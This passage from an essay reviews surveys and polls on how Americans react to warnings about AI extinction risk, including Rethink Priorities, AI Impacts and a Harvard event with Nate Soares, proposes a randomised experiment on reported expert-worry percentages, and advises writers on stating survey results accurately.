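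In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up with a new sample, in which 31% disagreed and explained why. Of those, 36% wrote that other problems were more important, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that AI was not a threat yet. So only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed and wrote that AI would not cause extinction, although others may have thought so too.

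Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that people who reject the comparison may still support action to reduce the risk. A writer who only wants to report what researchers think can avoid this problem by leaving out such comparisons.

### Which warnings people choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

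Like a top-worry question, this method only ranks the options against each other, so it doesn't show how persuasive any message is on its own. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different lines about extinction might have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and advise campaigners to start with jobs and children. That may be good advice for a campaign, but a journalist reporting how many researchers fear catastrophe can't change the subject to jobs just because readers prefer it.

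### When people hear both sides

AI Impacts came closer to measuring changes of mind in four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change theirs. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

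One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Asking people how compelling they find a warning may therefore reveal little about whether it changes their minds. This is another reason for caution about the test with 18 messages.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. One likely explanation is that it suggested experts put the chance at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%, so many people had reason to lower their estimates. If so, they understood the argument, and an accurate statement about experts can make readers less worried.

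Counterarguments may have a similar effect. In the first poll, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. After AI Impacts removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. But the first poll had only 40 participants, and other differences between the polls could explain the change.

A longer discussion at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his arguments for 35 minutes with a physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

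The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges such as 40–60% and the study counted each answer as the middle of its range. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

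*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* can't show how the general public would react. The audience was self-selected, and 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement. Some may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. No comparison group heard the warning without the objections, so it's unclear whether the objections weakened the warning's effect, strengthened it or made no difference.

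### An experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the share of worried AI experts and measures how readers respond. The closest research is on climate change. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that Americans became somewhat more convinced that people cause climate change after reading that 97% of climate scientists agree. Because 97% is nearly unanimous, the result doesn't show how readers respond to an evenly divided field.

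To fill the gap, researchers could randomly assign people to five groups and give them the same short article about AI, changing only one number. Four groups would read that 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the fifth would read no percentage. Half the readers in each of the first four groups would also learn what the other researchers answered. Since most of the numbers would be false, the researchers would need to tell participants the real ones afterwards. Using only real figures would create a different problem, because the 3% and the 51% come from different questions.

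Everyone would then estimate the danger themselves and say whether they support a specific policy, such as compulsory safety tests. They would also answer questions about what the researchers believe, such as whether most expect a catastrophe. Without those questions, a misleading article that frightened people would look like a success. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

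The experiment would have to be large. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups in the share who support a policy, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who would support it anyway. If p is 50% and the difference is five percentage points, that means 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 for all five. Testing the effect of the extra sentence within each group would take more.

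### Too long to persuade, or too short to be true

Campaigners can fairly object that most people won't read 150 words of survey results, and that those who do may lose interest before they reach the danger. The first AI Impacts poll partly supports this, since people seemed less worried when they also saw objections. But if a warning works only on people who haven't heard the other side, some of its effect comes from what it leaves out. Readers who later learn what was left out may also trust the next warning less.

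Length alone doesn't seem to stop people from being persuaded, at least if they have chosen to listen. The Harvard audience sat through an hour of discussion, and most of the newcomers became more worried. A short statement can also be specific. The 25-word version above includes a date, a threshold and the answers of both halves, yet it is only three words longer than the 2023 statement on extinction. It reports opinions, whereas the 2023 statement calls for action, but it is short enough to open a news article.

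A writer who has to shorten the full statement should cut the reasons and the second survey first, then the second threshold. The response rate should go only if there is no room for a second sentence. Even the shortest version should keep the event, the first threshold and the other researchers' answers. A link to the full statement doesn't justify a misleading headline, because many people will see only the headline. A writer can test the short version by showing it to somebody who hasn't seen the survey and asking what the other researchers think. If that person says the others see no danger, the sentence needs rewriting.
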